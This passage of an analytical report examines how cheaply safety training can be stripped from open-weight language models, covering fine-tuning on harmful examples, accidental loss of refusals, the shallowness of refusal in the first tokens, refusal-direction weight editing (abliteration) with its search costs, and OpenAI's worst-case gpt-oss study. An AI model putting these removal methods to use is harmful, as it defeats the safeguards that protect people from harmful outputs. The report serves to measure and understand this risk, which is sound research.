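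The times for standard fine-tuning fit the computation rules well. The larger model should take 70/8 = 8.75 times as long as the smaller one, and it took 9 times as long. At 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, each run would have processed about 800,000 tokens with recomputation, or 1.2 million without. That is 160 to 240 tokens for each of the 5,000 pairs, which is short but plausible. The claim that newer methods are three to five times faster fits the smaller model but not the larger one, where the time fell from 45 to 30 minutes, a factor of only 1.5.

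An H100 would need about 14 minutes for the same 70-billion-parameter run, at a cost of 70 cents at Spheron's November rate.

To measure refusals, Volkov used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with a classifier that judges whether a reply fulfills the request. In the six categories other than copyright, fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance from 0–23% of requests, depending on the category, to 86–97%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 6–40% to 91–100%. On copyright requests, compliance fell from 27% to 17% in the smaller model and hardly changed in the larger one. HarmBench counts a copyright request as fulfilled only if the model reproduces the protected text, so a model that doesn't refuse still fails if it can't reproduce the text.

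Volkov describes the loss of general ability as minimal, and on average it was. Across six short tests, the mean score fell by 1.5 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger, though there was a consistent loss in mathematics.

| School math problems (shortened GSM8K) | Original | QLoRA | The method with fewer trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.0% | 67.6% | 70.4% |
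| Llama 3 70B | 91.6% | 87.0% | 83.8% |

The shortened tests are noisy, so one drop of this size might be chance, but four drops out of four are less likely to be. The training may have damaged the model's ability to reason in several written steps, which the other five tests don't require. That would be consistent with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that training on one business task lowered scores on others. Better training data might avoid the loss, but it would cost more.

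The prices of $0.50 and $2.50 cover only one successful run. Volkov reused datasets from two earlier projects, including one that Lermen and colleagues had paid to generate, and doesn't count failed runs, testing or labor. Volkov's June summary compares its $0 with the earlier $200, but only the $200 includes the cost of generating the data. One day of an engineer's pay would exceed either figure.

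Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to pay even that much, because they can use an adapter that somebody else has trained. The adapter is a file of less than 100 MB that anyone with the same model can add to it. According to Volkov, a good modified version of Llama 3 70B was publicly available 20 days after the model's release.

### From hundreds of hours to minutes

Volkov also claims that better algorithms cut the computing time for removing safety training from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is based on Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford project that taught Meta's original LLaMA model, also from 2023, to follow instructions. That model had no safety training, so the figure doesn't measure the time needed to remove it. Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours with 7 billion parameters, which Volkov scales up to 223 GPU-hours for 65 billion.

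Five minutes is about 2,700 times shorter than 223 hours. Alpaca's training went through about 52,000 examples three times, for a total of about 156,000 readings. If Volkov's five-minute run read 5,000 pairs once, a factor of about 31 comes from reading fewer examples, and the remaining factor of about 86 comes from spending less time on each.

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller model, 65 to 8 billion parameters | 8 |
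| Less data, 156,000 to 5,000 example readings | 31 |
| Everything else, including software and LoRA | 11 |
| Total | about 2,700 |

The factor of 11 is what remains after accounting for the other two factors, but it is plausible. Volkov attributes a factor of eight to faster attention software alone, and freezing the weights also saves up to a third of the arithmetic. The weakest assumption is the amount of data, because Volkov also trained on a set of 18,000 pairs. The A100 could have processed only about 45 to 65 tokens per pair from that set in five minutes, so the smaller set seems more likely.

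Volkov chose the two models because they score about the same on MMLU, so someone who wants that level of ability can use the smaller one and get an eightfold reduction. That reduction comes from Meta learning to train better small models, and it doesn't help someone who wants to modify the largest model available. At 70 billion parameters, the reduction is about 320-fold, from 240 hours to 45 minutes.

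Using less data accounts for the largest share of the reduction, and it required no new technology. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) tested Llama 2-Chat 7B on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 scoring the replies. Fine-tuning on 50 harmful examples raised the percentage of replies given the worst possible score from 0.3% to 80%, and using 100 examples didn't raise it further. If training processed 100,000 tokens in total, the computation would take about half a minute on an A100, though one A100 doesn't have enough memory for standard full fine-tuning of the model.

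The middle figure of tens of hours in 2023 therefore reflects one team's approach rather than what the job required. That team fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 13B on the 18,000 pairs. At 300 tokens per pair, one pass should take about an hour on an A100, so the rest of the time presumably went on repeated passes or slow software. It seems that software made the job roughly ten times cheaper, and that people also discovered how little training it had always needed.

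### Losing refusals by accident

In the same study, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the user doesn't intend it to. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public datasets of ordinary requests and helpful answers, going through each dataset once. They used Meta's recommended settings for Llama 2.

| Training data | Model | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
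|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget some of its earlier training, as models often do when they learn something new, or training it to be helpful may work directly against training it to refuse. In every case they examined, the models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful request, which could mean that the original safety training covered these topics less well.

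Fine-tuning that weakens safety training by accident has a much smaller effect than fine-tuning meant to remove it. Ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the job cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's checks at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples in the researchers' largest set. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, so those checks may have improved since.

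A company that fine-tunes an open model for its own customers has to test refusals again, because the developer's safety tests no longer apply to the modified model. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, adding examples of refusals to the training data reduced the rate of harmful replies from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

### Why so little training is enough

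A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that begins by agreeing will probably continue with an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the rest of the model's behavior much as it was.

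Without safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests. When researchers made each reply start with a few words of refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. The rate for Google's Gemma 7B, also without safety training, fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. The models had evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal is usually followed by more refusal. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making the opening words of a refusal more likely. Llama 2-Chat, the safety-trained version, began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

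The researchers then compared models before and after safety training, one token at a time. For position t in a harmful answer, they computed

D<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>v</sub> p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the probability from the original model, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D<sub>t</sub> is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When the researchers supplied a short stretch of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

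Ordinary training methods do little to make a model refuse beyond the first few tokens of its reply. People who write example refusals don't start them with half of a harmful answer, so the examples don't show the model how to stop partway through one. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful later tokens that a penalty could train it to avoid.

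Fine-tuning undoes safety training quickly because it makes the largest corrections where the model's predictions are most wrong. The training error for an answer is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each. If a safety-trained model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001, that token adds 6.9 to the error, while a later token with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. In an experiment on Llama 2-Chat 7B, the error and gradients were largest for the first few tokens, and the predictions for those tokens changed most. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

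This is also consistent with the accidental loss of safety training. Ordinary instruction data consists almost entirely of answers, so training on it makes every reply a little more likely to begin like an answer instead of a refusal.

The evidence comes from models with about 7 billion parameters, and the explanation may be incomplete for newer ones, especially those that reason at length before they reply. Safety training can also be made to affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the safety examples used to train three models. Between the 20th and the 100th token of a harmful answer, the new order suppressed the harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. The models were then better at resisting attacks in which someone else supplied the start of the reply. Deliberate retraining is harder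 to withstand, because a person with the weights can train on the later tokens too.

### What is known about current models

No independent evaluation appears to state the cost of removing a current open model's safety training by fine-tuning, including for Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot AI's 2026 models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, fine-tunes Llama models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and measures how much dangerous ability this makes available. It multiplies a model's accuracy on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons by the share of harmful biology requests it complies with, and compares the result before and after fine-tuning. By this measure, fine-tuning makes more dangerous ability available in a more knowledgeable model, even if its refusals are no easier to remove. In July 2026, the British and American governments'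 AI testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which concentrates on what the model can do in cyberattacks rather than the cost of retraining it.

The cost for a model of Kimi K2's size has to be estimated because no measurement is available. Volkov's runs seem to have used about a million tokens. Training a model of that size on that much text would cost about $4 on the rented server described earlier, but setup problems would probably raise the total to a few hundred dollars, not counting skilled labor.

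The estimate assumes that removing a trillion-parameter model's refusals takes as little training as removing Llama's did. Model size made no obvious difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but those models were dense rather than mixture-of-experts, and their developer had not tried to make the safety training hard to remove. Volkov expected the cost to fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025. Volkov also planned a second version of the paper that would also measure the quality of the modified models' answers, but had not posted it by January 2026.

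## Removing refusals by editing weights without training

Volkov's third method calculates new weights directly instead of training them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), while studying what happens inside chat models when they refuse. People who use the method call it abliteration.

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. In each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the researchers found one direction on which refusal largely depended. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Changing the weights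 so that they no longer produce this direction makes the suppression permanent. The edited model runs on the same hardware and software as the original.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals were more like one another than like refusals of tasks the model can't do or the user hasn't described clearly. However, adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused harmful and harmless requests. Removing one left other components of refusal in place. This helps explain why the simplest edit works well on some models and poorly on others.

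Arditi and colleagues' edited models fulfilled between 4% and 84% of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Part of this spread came from the developers' default instructions, which had a much stronger effect in one model family than in the other. For the largest model in each of five families, editing changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because many of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, topics on which a model trained to refuse tends to answer cautiously.

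### The memory and arithmetic of an edit

The software runs the model on some text, records its internal state, and then recalculates some of the weights. This needs no backward pass, so there are no gradients or optimizer state to store. The software can also discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, so memory mostly holds the weights, as in ordinary use. The table leaves out activations and caches.

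| Method | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 128 GB | 1,120 GB | 16,000 GB |
| Editing 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB | 2,000 GB |
| QLoRA, frozen weights only | 0.52 | 4.1 GB | 36 GB | 516 GB |

Editing the weights needs an eighth of the memory that full fine-tuning does, but only slightly less than LoRA. QLoRA can fit on a smaller GPU than a 16-bit edit.

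Editing the weights doesn't require loading the whole model into memory at once. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited the model files on disk piece by piece because their largest model, with about a trillion parameters, takes up more than 1.1 TB. They still needed a machine large enough to run each model, both to measure its internal state and to test the result.

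The measurement itself takes very little arithmetic. A forward pass takes 2N operations per token, so processing 10,000 tokens with a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token takes

2 × 32 billion × 10,000 = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

An H100 at the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need 1.6 seconds, and a gaming card at 10¹⁴ would need 6.4 seconds. Recalculating the weights takes a few operations per changed weight, or about a hundredth of a second on the H100 even for a trillion weights. Reading a 1.1 TB file from a drive at 3 GB per second takes about six minutes. The difficulty with a very large model is therefore having enough space to hold it.

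Editing the weights is no cheaper than a short fine-tuning run. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5, while Volkov fine-tuned a model of that size for under $2.50. Editing's main advantage is that it takes less preparation. Fine-tuning needs a set of harmful requests with compliant answers, which Lermen and colleagues paid to generate, while editing needs only the requests.

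### Why searching and testing cost more than the edit

The arithmetic takes a few seconds on a 70-billion-parameter model and should cost less than a cent, so nearly all of the $5 must go to loading the model and finding an edit that works. The edit has to be strong enough to remove refusals but not so strong that it damages the model. The right strength differs between models, so automated tools create many edited versions and test each one.

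*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the computing resources required. Each search tried 100 edited versions of a model, and each version answered 100 harmful requests with up to 100 tokens per answer. Each search therefore generated up to a million tokens, 100 times as many as in the measurement above. Generating a million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 160 seconds at the H100's assumed speed. The searches took several times longer, presumably because memory bandwidth limits how fast a GPU generates text.

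The table gives the times for models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. The costs are based on $2.98 an hour, the lowest price assumed for an H200.

| Type of search | Median time on one H200 | Range | Cost at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on refusal directions | 18 minutes | 10–62 minutes | $0.90 |
| Newer optimization method | 81 minutes | 50–96 minutes | $4.02 |

The newer method treats each weight matrix it edits as a small optimization problem instead of looking for a refusal direction. The aim is to make the model's internal response to harmful requests more like its response to harmless ones, while keeping its answers to harmless requests the same. This takes longer to calculate, but it doesn't involve training the whole model.

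Young recorded 32.7 GPU-hours of searching, 33.8 of evaluating the finished models and 2.9 in which other models judged the answers. Failed or aborted runs account for 6.1 of these hours. At Spheron's November rates, the two rented GPUs would have cost about $116 for the whole study, which evaluated 74 models. Someone who wants one working model and tests it less carefully would spend far less.

The hardware Young used also supports the claim that editing needs little more memory than running the model. The larger models take up 45 to 66 GB at 16 bits, and each fit on one H200. Young edited two smaller models, of 15 and 9 GB, on a 24 GB gaming card. Three of the searches on the 9 GB model ran out of memory when generating 128 answers at once but succeeded with 64, because each answer in progress needs its own cache.

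### Are newer models harder to edit?

The developer of the newer method claims that edits based on refusal directions increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. On each model, Young ran three or four direction-based searches and one search with the newer method. Every search had the same number of attempts and the same limit on how much the edit could change the start of the model's answers to harmless requests. An automatic judge then counted refusals of 972 harmful requests that the searches had not used.

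The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's for each pair, in percentage points. A positive number after editing means that the newer model kept more of its refusals.

| Parameters, older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits, average | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 27 billion | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| 27 and 31 billion | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
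| 32 and 32 billion | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| 22 and 24 billion | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| 7 and 4 billion | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The pairs show no consistent trend, so testing only one could have been misleading. The pair of 32-billion-parameter models fits the developer's claim well, because the direction-based edits were much less effective on the newer model, while the other method was about equally effective on both. But in the first pair, the newer method lost the most effectiveness.

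Chance also has a large effect on these numbers. Young repeated the ten searches on the smallest pair with a different random starting point, and the refusal rate changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The difference of 14.2 points in the table's last row disappeared. Young ran each search on the larger models only once. Young allowed for this kind of variation in two ways, and only one increase, the 36.9 points in the third row, was clearly larger than chance under both.

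When estimating cost, the best result for each model matters more than the average. The eight larger models refused 56% to 90% of the harmful requests before editing, and 0.6% to 27% after the most successful of the four edits. Running all four searches on one model to find the best edit would take about two and a quarter hours and cost about $7. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model, so these results understate what is possible. One of the four refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's version, with little difference in general ability.

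A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee useful answers. A second automatic judge rated about three-quarters of the larger edited models' non-refusing answers as harmful, and no person checked either judge's decisions. An aggressive edit can also damage the model. In one of Young's additional tests, an adjusted edit halved the refusals that remained after the standard edit, but the model's average score on five ability tests fell by 21 points.

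### Twenty-four models, up to a trillion parameters

Hadetskyi and colleagues worked with models from many developers and in a wider range of sizes, from 0.6 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They applied one fixed procedure to 24 models at six levels of intensity, without searching for the best edit for each model. All three researchers work for Cracken AI, a security company that wants models for authorized attacks on its clients' systems. They aimed to remove refusals of cybersecurity requests and keep other refusals.

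The work took about 600 GPU-hours, or 75 hours on a server with eight H200s. At $2.98 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $1,800, or an average of $75 per model, although the largest models must have cost more. Testing probably took most of the GPU time. The researchers used 666 prompts to measure refusals and about 1,400 exam questions to check general ability. If every version of every model answered all of them, there were roughly 350,000 answers. They measured each model's internal state only once and reused the result for all six intensities.

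A model's size was a poor predictor of how easily it lost its refusals. Of 24 models, 12 were classified as highly susceptible, 7 as partly susceptible and 5 as resistant.

| Model | Largest reduction in refusals, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 38.9 |
| 14 billion, same family as the 8-billion model | 1.4 |
| 123 billion | 0.0 |
| About 1 trillion | 22.8 |

The method worked even on the trillion-parameter model, but the measured drop in refusals depended heavily on the test. The model's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on the researchers' own prompts. On prompts from standard benchmarks, its refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. The researchers observed that an edited model complies most readily with requests similar to those used to make the edit. Like Lermen and colleagues, they counted refusals by matching stock phrases.

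"Resistant" here means resistant to one fixed procedure. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can edit these models, although those tools remove refusals on every subject, not only cybersecurity. Young's results support this, since the searches reduced refusals from 74% to 4% in a model that appears to be a slightly later version of one of the five resistant ones. A model that doesn't respond to a cheap standard edit may therefore need only a search costing a few dollars to remove its refusals, unless its developer has specifically trained it to withstand such edits.

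Hadetskyi and colleagues suggest that the method of safety training predicts susceptibility better than model size does. The evidence is fairly weak. Developers tend to use the same method for all their models, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else they do. The researchers also say that one method consistently gives reductions of only 5 to 8 points, but the 8-billion-parameter model in the table was trained with that method and had a reduction of 38.9.

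### Is a $400 laptop enough?

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, quotes Noam Schwartz, the head of an AI security company, as saying that anyone with internet access and "a laptop for like 400 bucks" can now do this at home. The report doesn't give the laptop's memory or the model's size, and it isn't clear whether Schwartz means editing a model or running one that somebody else has edited.

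A laptop at that price probably has 8 or 16 GB of memory, which the operating system and other programs also use. The memory calculation gives these results for such a laptop.

| Task | Memory for the weights | Laptop with 8 GB | Laptop with 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 4 GB | Barely | Yes |
| Edit a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 8–9 GB | No | Yes, slowly |
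| Edit an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 16 GB | No | No |
| Run a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 16 GB | No | No |
| Run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 500 GB | No | No |

(Offloading to the drive could make some of the impossible cases possible, but usually too slowly for everyday use.)

The claim is true for running small models. If the laptop's memory moves 50 GB per second, an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits could produce about 12 tokens per second, faster than most people read. The claim is true for editing only if the model is very small, and even then the work is slow. A search like Young's on a 4-billion-parameter model takes up to 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the generated tokens. A laptop processor that sustains 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second would need about four and a half hours for the arithmetic alone. If it lost as much time to other delays as Young's H200 did,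 the search would take more than a day. The report's figure of as little as a few minutes for editing is plausible for a small model on a good graphics card, but not for a full search on this laptop.

Schwartz also says everyone can download and run a state-of-the-art model, but the largest open-weight models, like the trillion-parameter one in the table, are far too big for this laptop.

### Ready-made copies and hosted access

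As with fine-tuned adapters, most people can use a model that somebody else has already edited. According to the NPR report, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, listed more than 6,000 models edited this way in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it also includes models with other labels that indicate missing safeguards.

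These figures count uploads, and one original model can account for many of them. Young alone published 41 edited models made from nine originals. The number of different models available without refusals must therefore be much smaller than 6,000, but popular models seem well covered. Young found that somebody else had already published a version without refusals for nine of the ten models in the study.

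One person with a suitable machine can edit and test a model, and anyone who downloads the resulting file needs only enough hardware to run it. At 4 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model needs a card with 24 GB of memory, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 40 GB. People who download the file have to trust the uploader, however, because it may be badly damaged or contain hidden changes of the kind that Goel and colleagues found hard to detect.

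With hosted access, users don't even need a graphics card. SC Media, a security news site, describes a company that runs edited versions of open-weight models on its own servers, where customers can use them through a web browser or connect their own programs. It presents the service as a tool for security testing. Customers can add their own restrictions, but the company had not yet introduced reliable identity checks. A customer could use a large model this way from the $400 laptop but, as with hosted fine-tuning, would give up privacy and control.

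## What removing refusals does not add: the gpt-oss test

Removing a model's refusals makes it willing to answer but doesn't teach it anything new. How useful its answers are depends on what the model could already do, and improving that ability takes separate work at additional cost. OpenAI tried both removing refusals and improving ability on gpt-oss-120b before it published the weights in August 2025. Until then, developers had mostly reported how often the released version of an open model refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to a model that anyone can alter.

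### What OpenAI trained and measured

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) considers an attacker with technical skill, good reinforcement learning software, access to specialist data and at least a million dollars for GPU time. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. The researchers simulated the attacker using the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

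The researchers rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To make gpt-oss more capable, OpenAI trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles from security competitions. It compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model, o3. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

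The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological risks | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
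| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better, even before the extra training |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Much of an apparent gain in ability can come from willingness to answer alone. On the written-answer test, the released model scored 0 because it always refused, while the trained version beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. The trained version was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for that weakness. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser.

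Removing refusals could not improve the cybersecurity scores, because the original model never refused any of the tests. Training raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. The researchers also used five simulated computer networks, where a complete attack requires many linked steps. Without hints, every model scored 0% on these.

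Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points in cybersecurity. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or dropped a promising approach too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention doing so on a live system.

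Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models but didn't significantly advance them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The researchers didn't give the rival models the same training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens their conclusion. It also means nobody knows how capable the rivals would have become with that training. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and the researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a later attacker might get more out of the same weights.

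### Why new ability costs more

A safety-trained model can already write an answer that complies with a harmful request. Fine-tuning only has to make that answer more likely, and the model learns from every token of each example. In Qi and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2, six updates were enough to do this.

Reinforcement learning for a new skill has much less to work with, because it depends on the model sometimes succeeding. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts include at least one success is

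1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is almost 100% for a task that the model solves half the time, 15% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, and 1.6% for one it solves once in a thousand. When every attempt fails, the score doesn't show which one came closest. The simulated networks, where scores were 0%, would have been very hard to learn from this way. Training can give partial credit or start with easier tasks, but someone has to design the scoring or the tasks.

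The attempts also take computation. If a dataset has 250 tasks and the model makes 16 attempts at each, using 50,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the dataset generates 200 million tokens. That is about 200 times as many as Volkov's runs seem to have used to remove Llama 3's refusals. Training may need many passes.

Removing refusals and adding capabilities also differ in the data and expertise they require. Software or another model can check whether an answer is a refusal, but checking whether a lab procedure would work takes a specialist. For one of OpenAI's tests, biologists with doctorates wrote problems from protocols they had used, and twelve others took the test to set a baseline. Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

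OpenAI disclosed the general method and gave "7 figures USD in GPU hours" as an example of the attacker's budget. It didn't disclose how much computation it actually used, or how that was divided between removing refusals and adding new abilities. The budget is therefore an assumption about the attacker, not a reported cost of the test.

At $2.98 an hour, a budget of $1 million would pay for about 336,000 hours on an H100, or a thousand H100s for two weeks. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, they would perform 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a tenth of the 4.9 × 10²⁴ that the research organization Epoch AI lists for gpt-oss-120b's original training. The real figure would be lower, because GPUs run less efficiently when they generate text. Fine-tuning the same model on a million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 75 seconds on one H100 at that speed, and cost 6 cents.

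But few gains in ability cost anywhere near $1 million. The Kimi K3 run that LMSYS described greatly improved a math score for about $2,300 at the H100's rate. Math suits this kind of training because software can check the answers and the model already solved many of the problems. The cost of adding a dangerous skill probably depends less on GPU prices than on whether the model already succeeds sometimes and whether anyone can score its attempts cheaply.

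### Larger models have more to expose

If removing refusals only exposes existing ability, it should expose more in a more capable model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) defines a model's safety gap as the difference between its usable dangerous ability before and after the removal, and measures it on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers used a server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB of GPU memory, and the largest model fitted only because they stored it at 8 bits per parameter.

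On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing refusals didn't noticeably change these scores. What changed was compliance with harmful biology requests, which rose from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. (The 70-billion-parameter model complied more often than the others even before modification.)

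FAR.AI measures usable ability as accuracy multiplied by compliance. The table shows this measure for the smallest and largest models, assuming that each complied with 5% of requests before modification and 95% after. The last row corrects for guessing, since guessing at random would get about 25% of four-choice questions right.

| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
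| Usable ability before removal | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Usable ability after removal | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| The same, corrected for guessing | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Before modification, the two models look almost equally safe. After modification, the larger model has about one and a half times as much usable ability as the smaller one by the original measure, and twice as much by the corrected one. A developer who tests only the released versions would miss this difference.

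The product is a rough measure, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy is measured on harmless questions with set answers, and compliance on separate, open-ended requests. A model might choose the right option on the multiple-choice test but do poorly when it has to write out a procedure, in which case the measure overstates the danger. The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, but two model families are a small sample.

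### Damage from the modification

Removing refusals can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Dombrowski and colleagues had another model rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. The fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Models with edited weights scored about the same as before. With only 100 questions, chance could explain part of a 10-point drop but not a 30-point one.

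The multiple-choice test showed none of this damage, probably because the researchers only checked which of four letters the model gave the highest probability. A model can keep the knowledge this measures and still write worse answers, as the math scores of Volkov's Llama 3 models also suggest.

The damage seems to depend on how carefully someone does the work. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned on 51 examples, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning and preserved its model's science score. Editing can also do damage, as Young's aggressive edit showed. People who remove refusals cheaply therefore risk a worse model, and they may not notice if they check only whether it still refuses.

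### Open models since August 2025

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the models available in mid-2025, and that comparison is now out of date. The table gives Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Release | Weights | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Closed | 147.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Open | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | Open | 145.8 |
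| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 158.2 |

Two of the open models OpenAI used for comparison already scored higher than gpt-oss on this index, which supports the company's claim that the release didn't advance the frontier. By early 2026, open models had passed o3, the closed model OpenAI used as its upper reference point. The scores have error margins of several points, and the index doesn't measure biology or hacking specifically.

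Closed models have also improved, so the gap between open and closed models has changed little. Epoch AI put the best open models an average of three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in its May 2026 update.

Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are somewhat longer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. The Decoder reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which also found that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, open models can complete hacking tasks about half as long as those the best closed models can complete.

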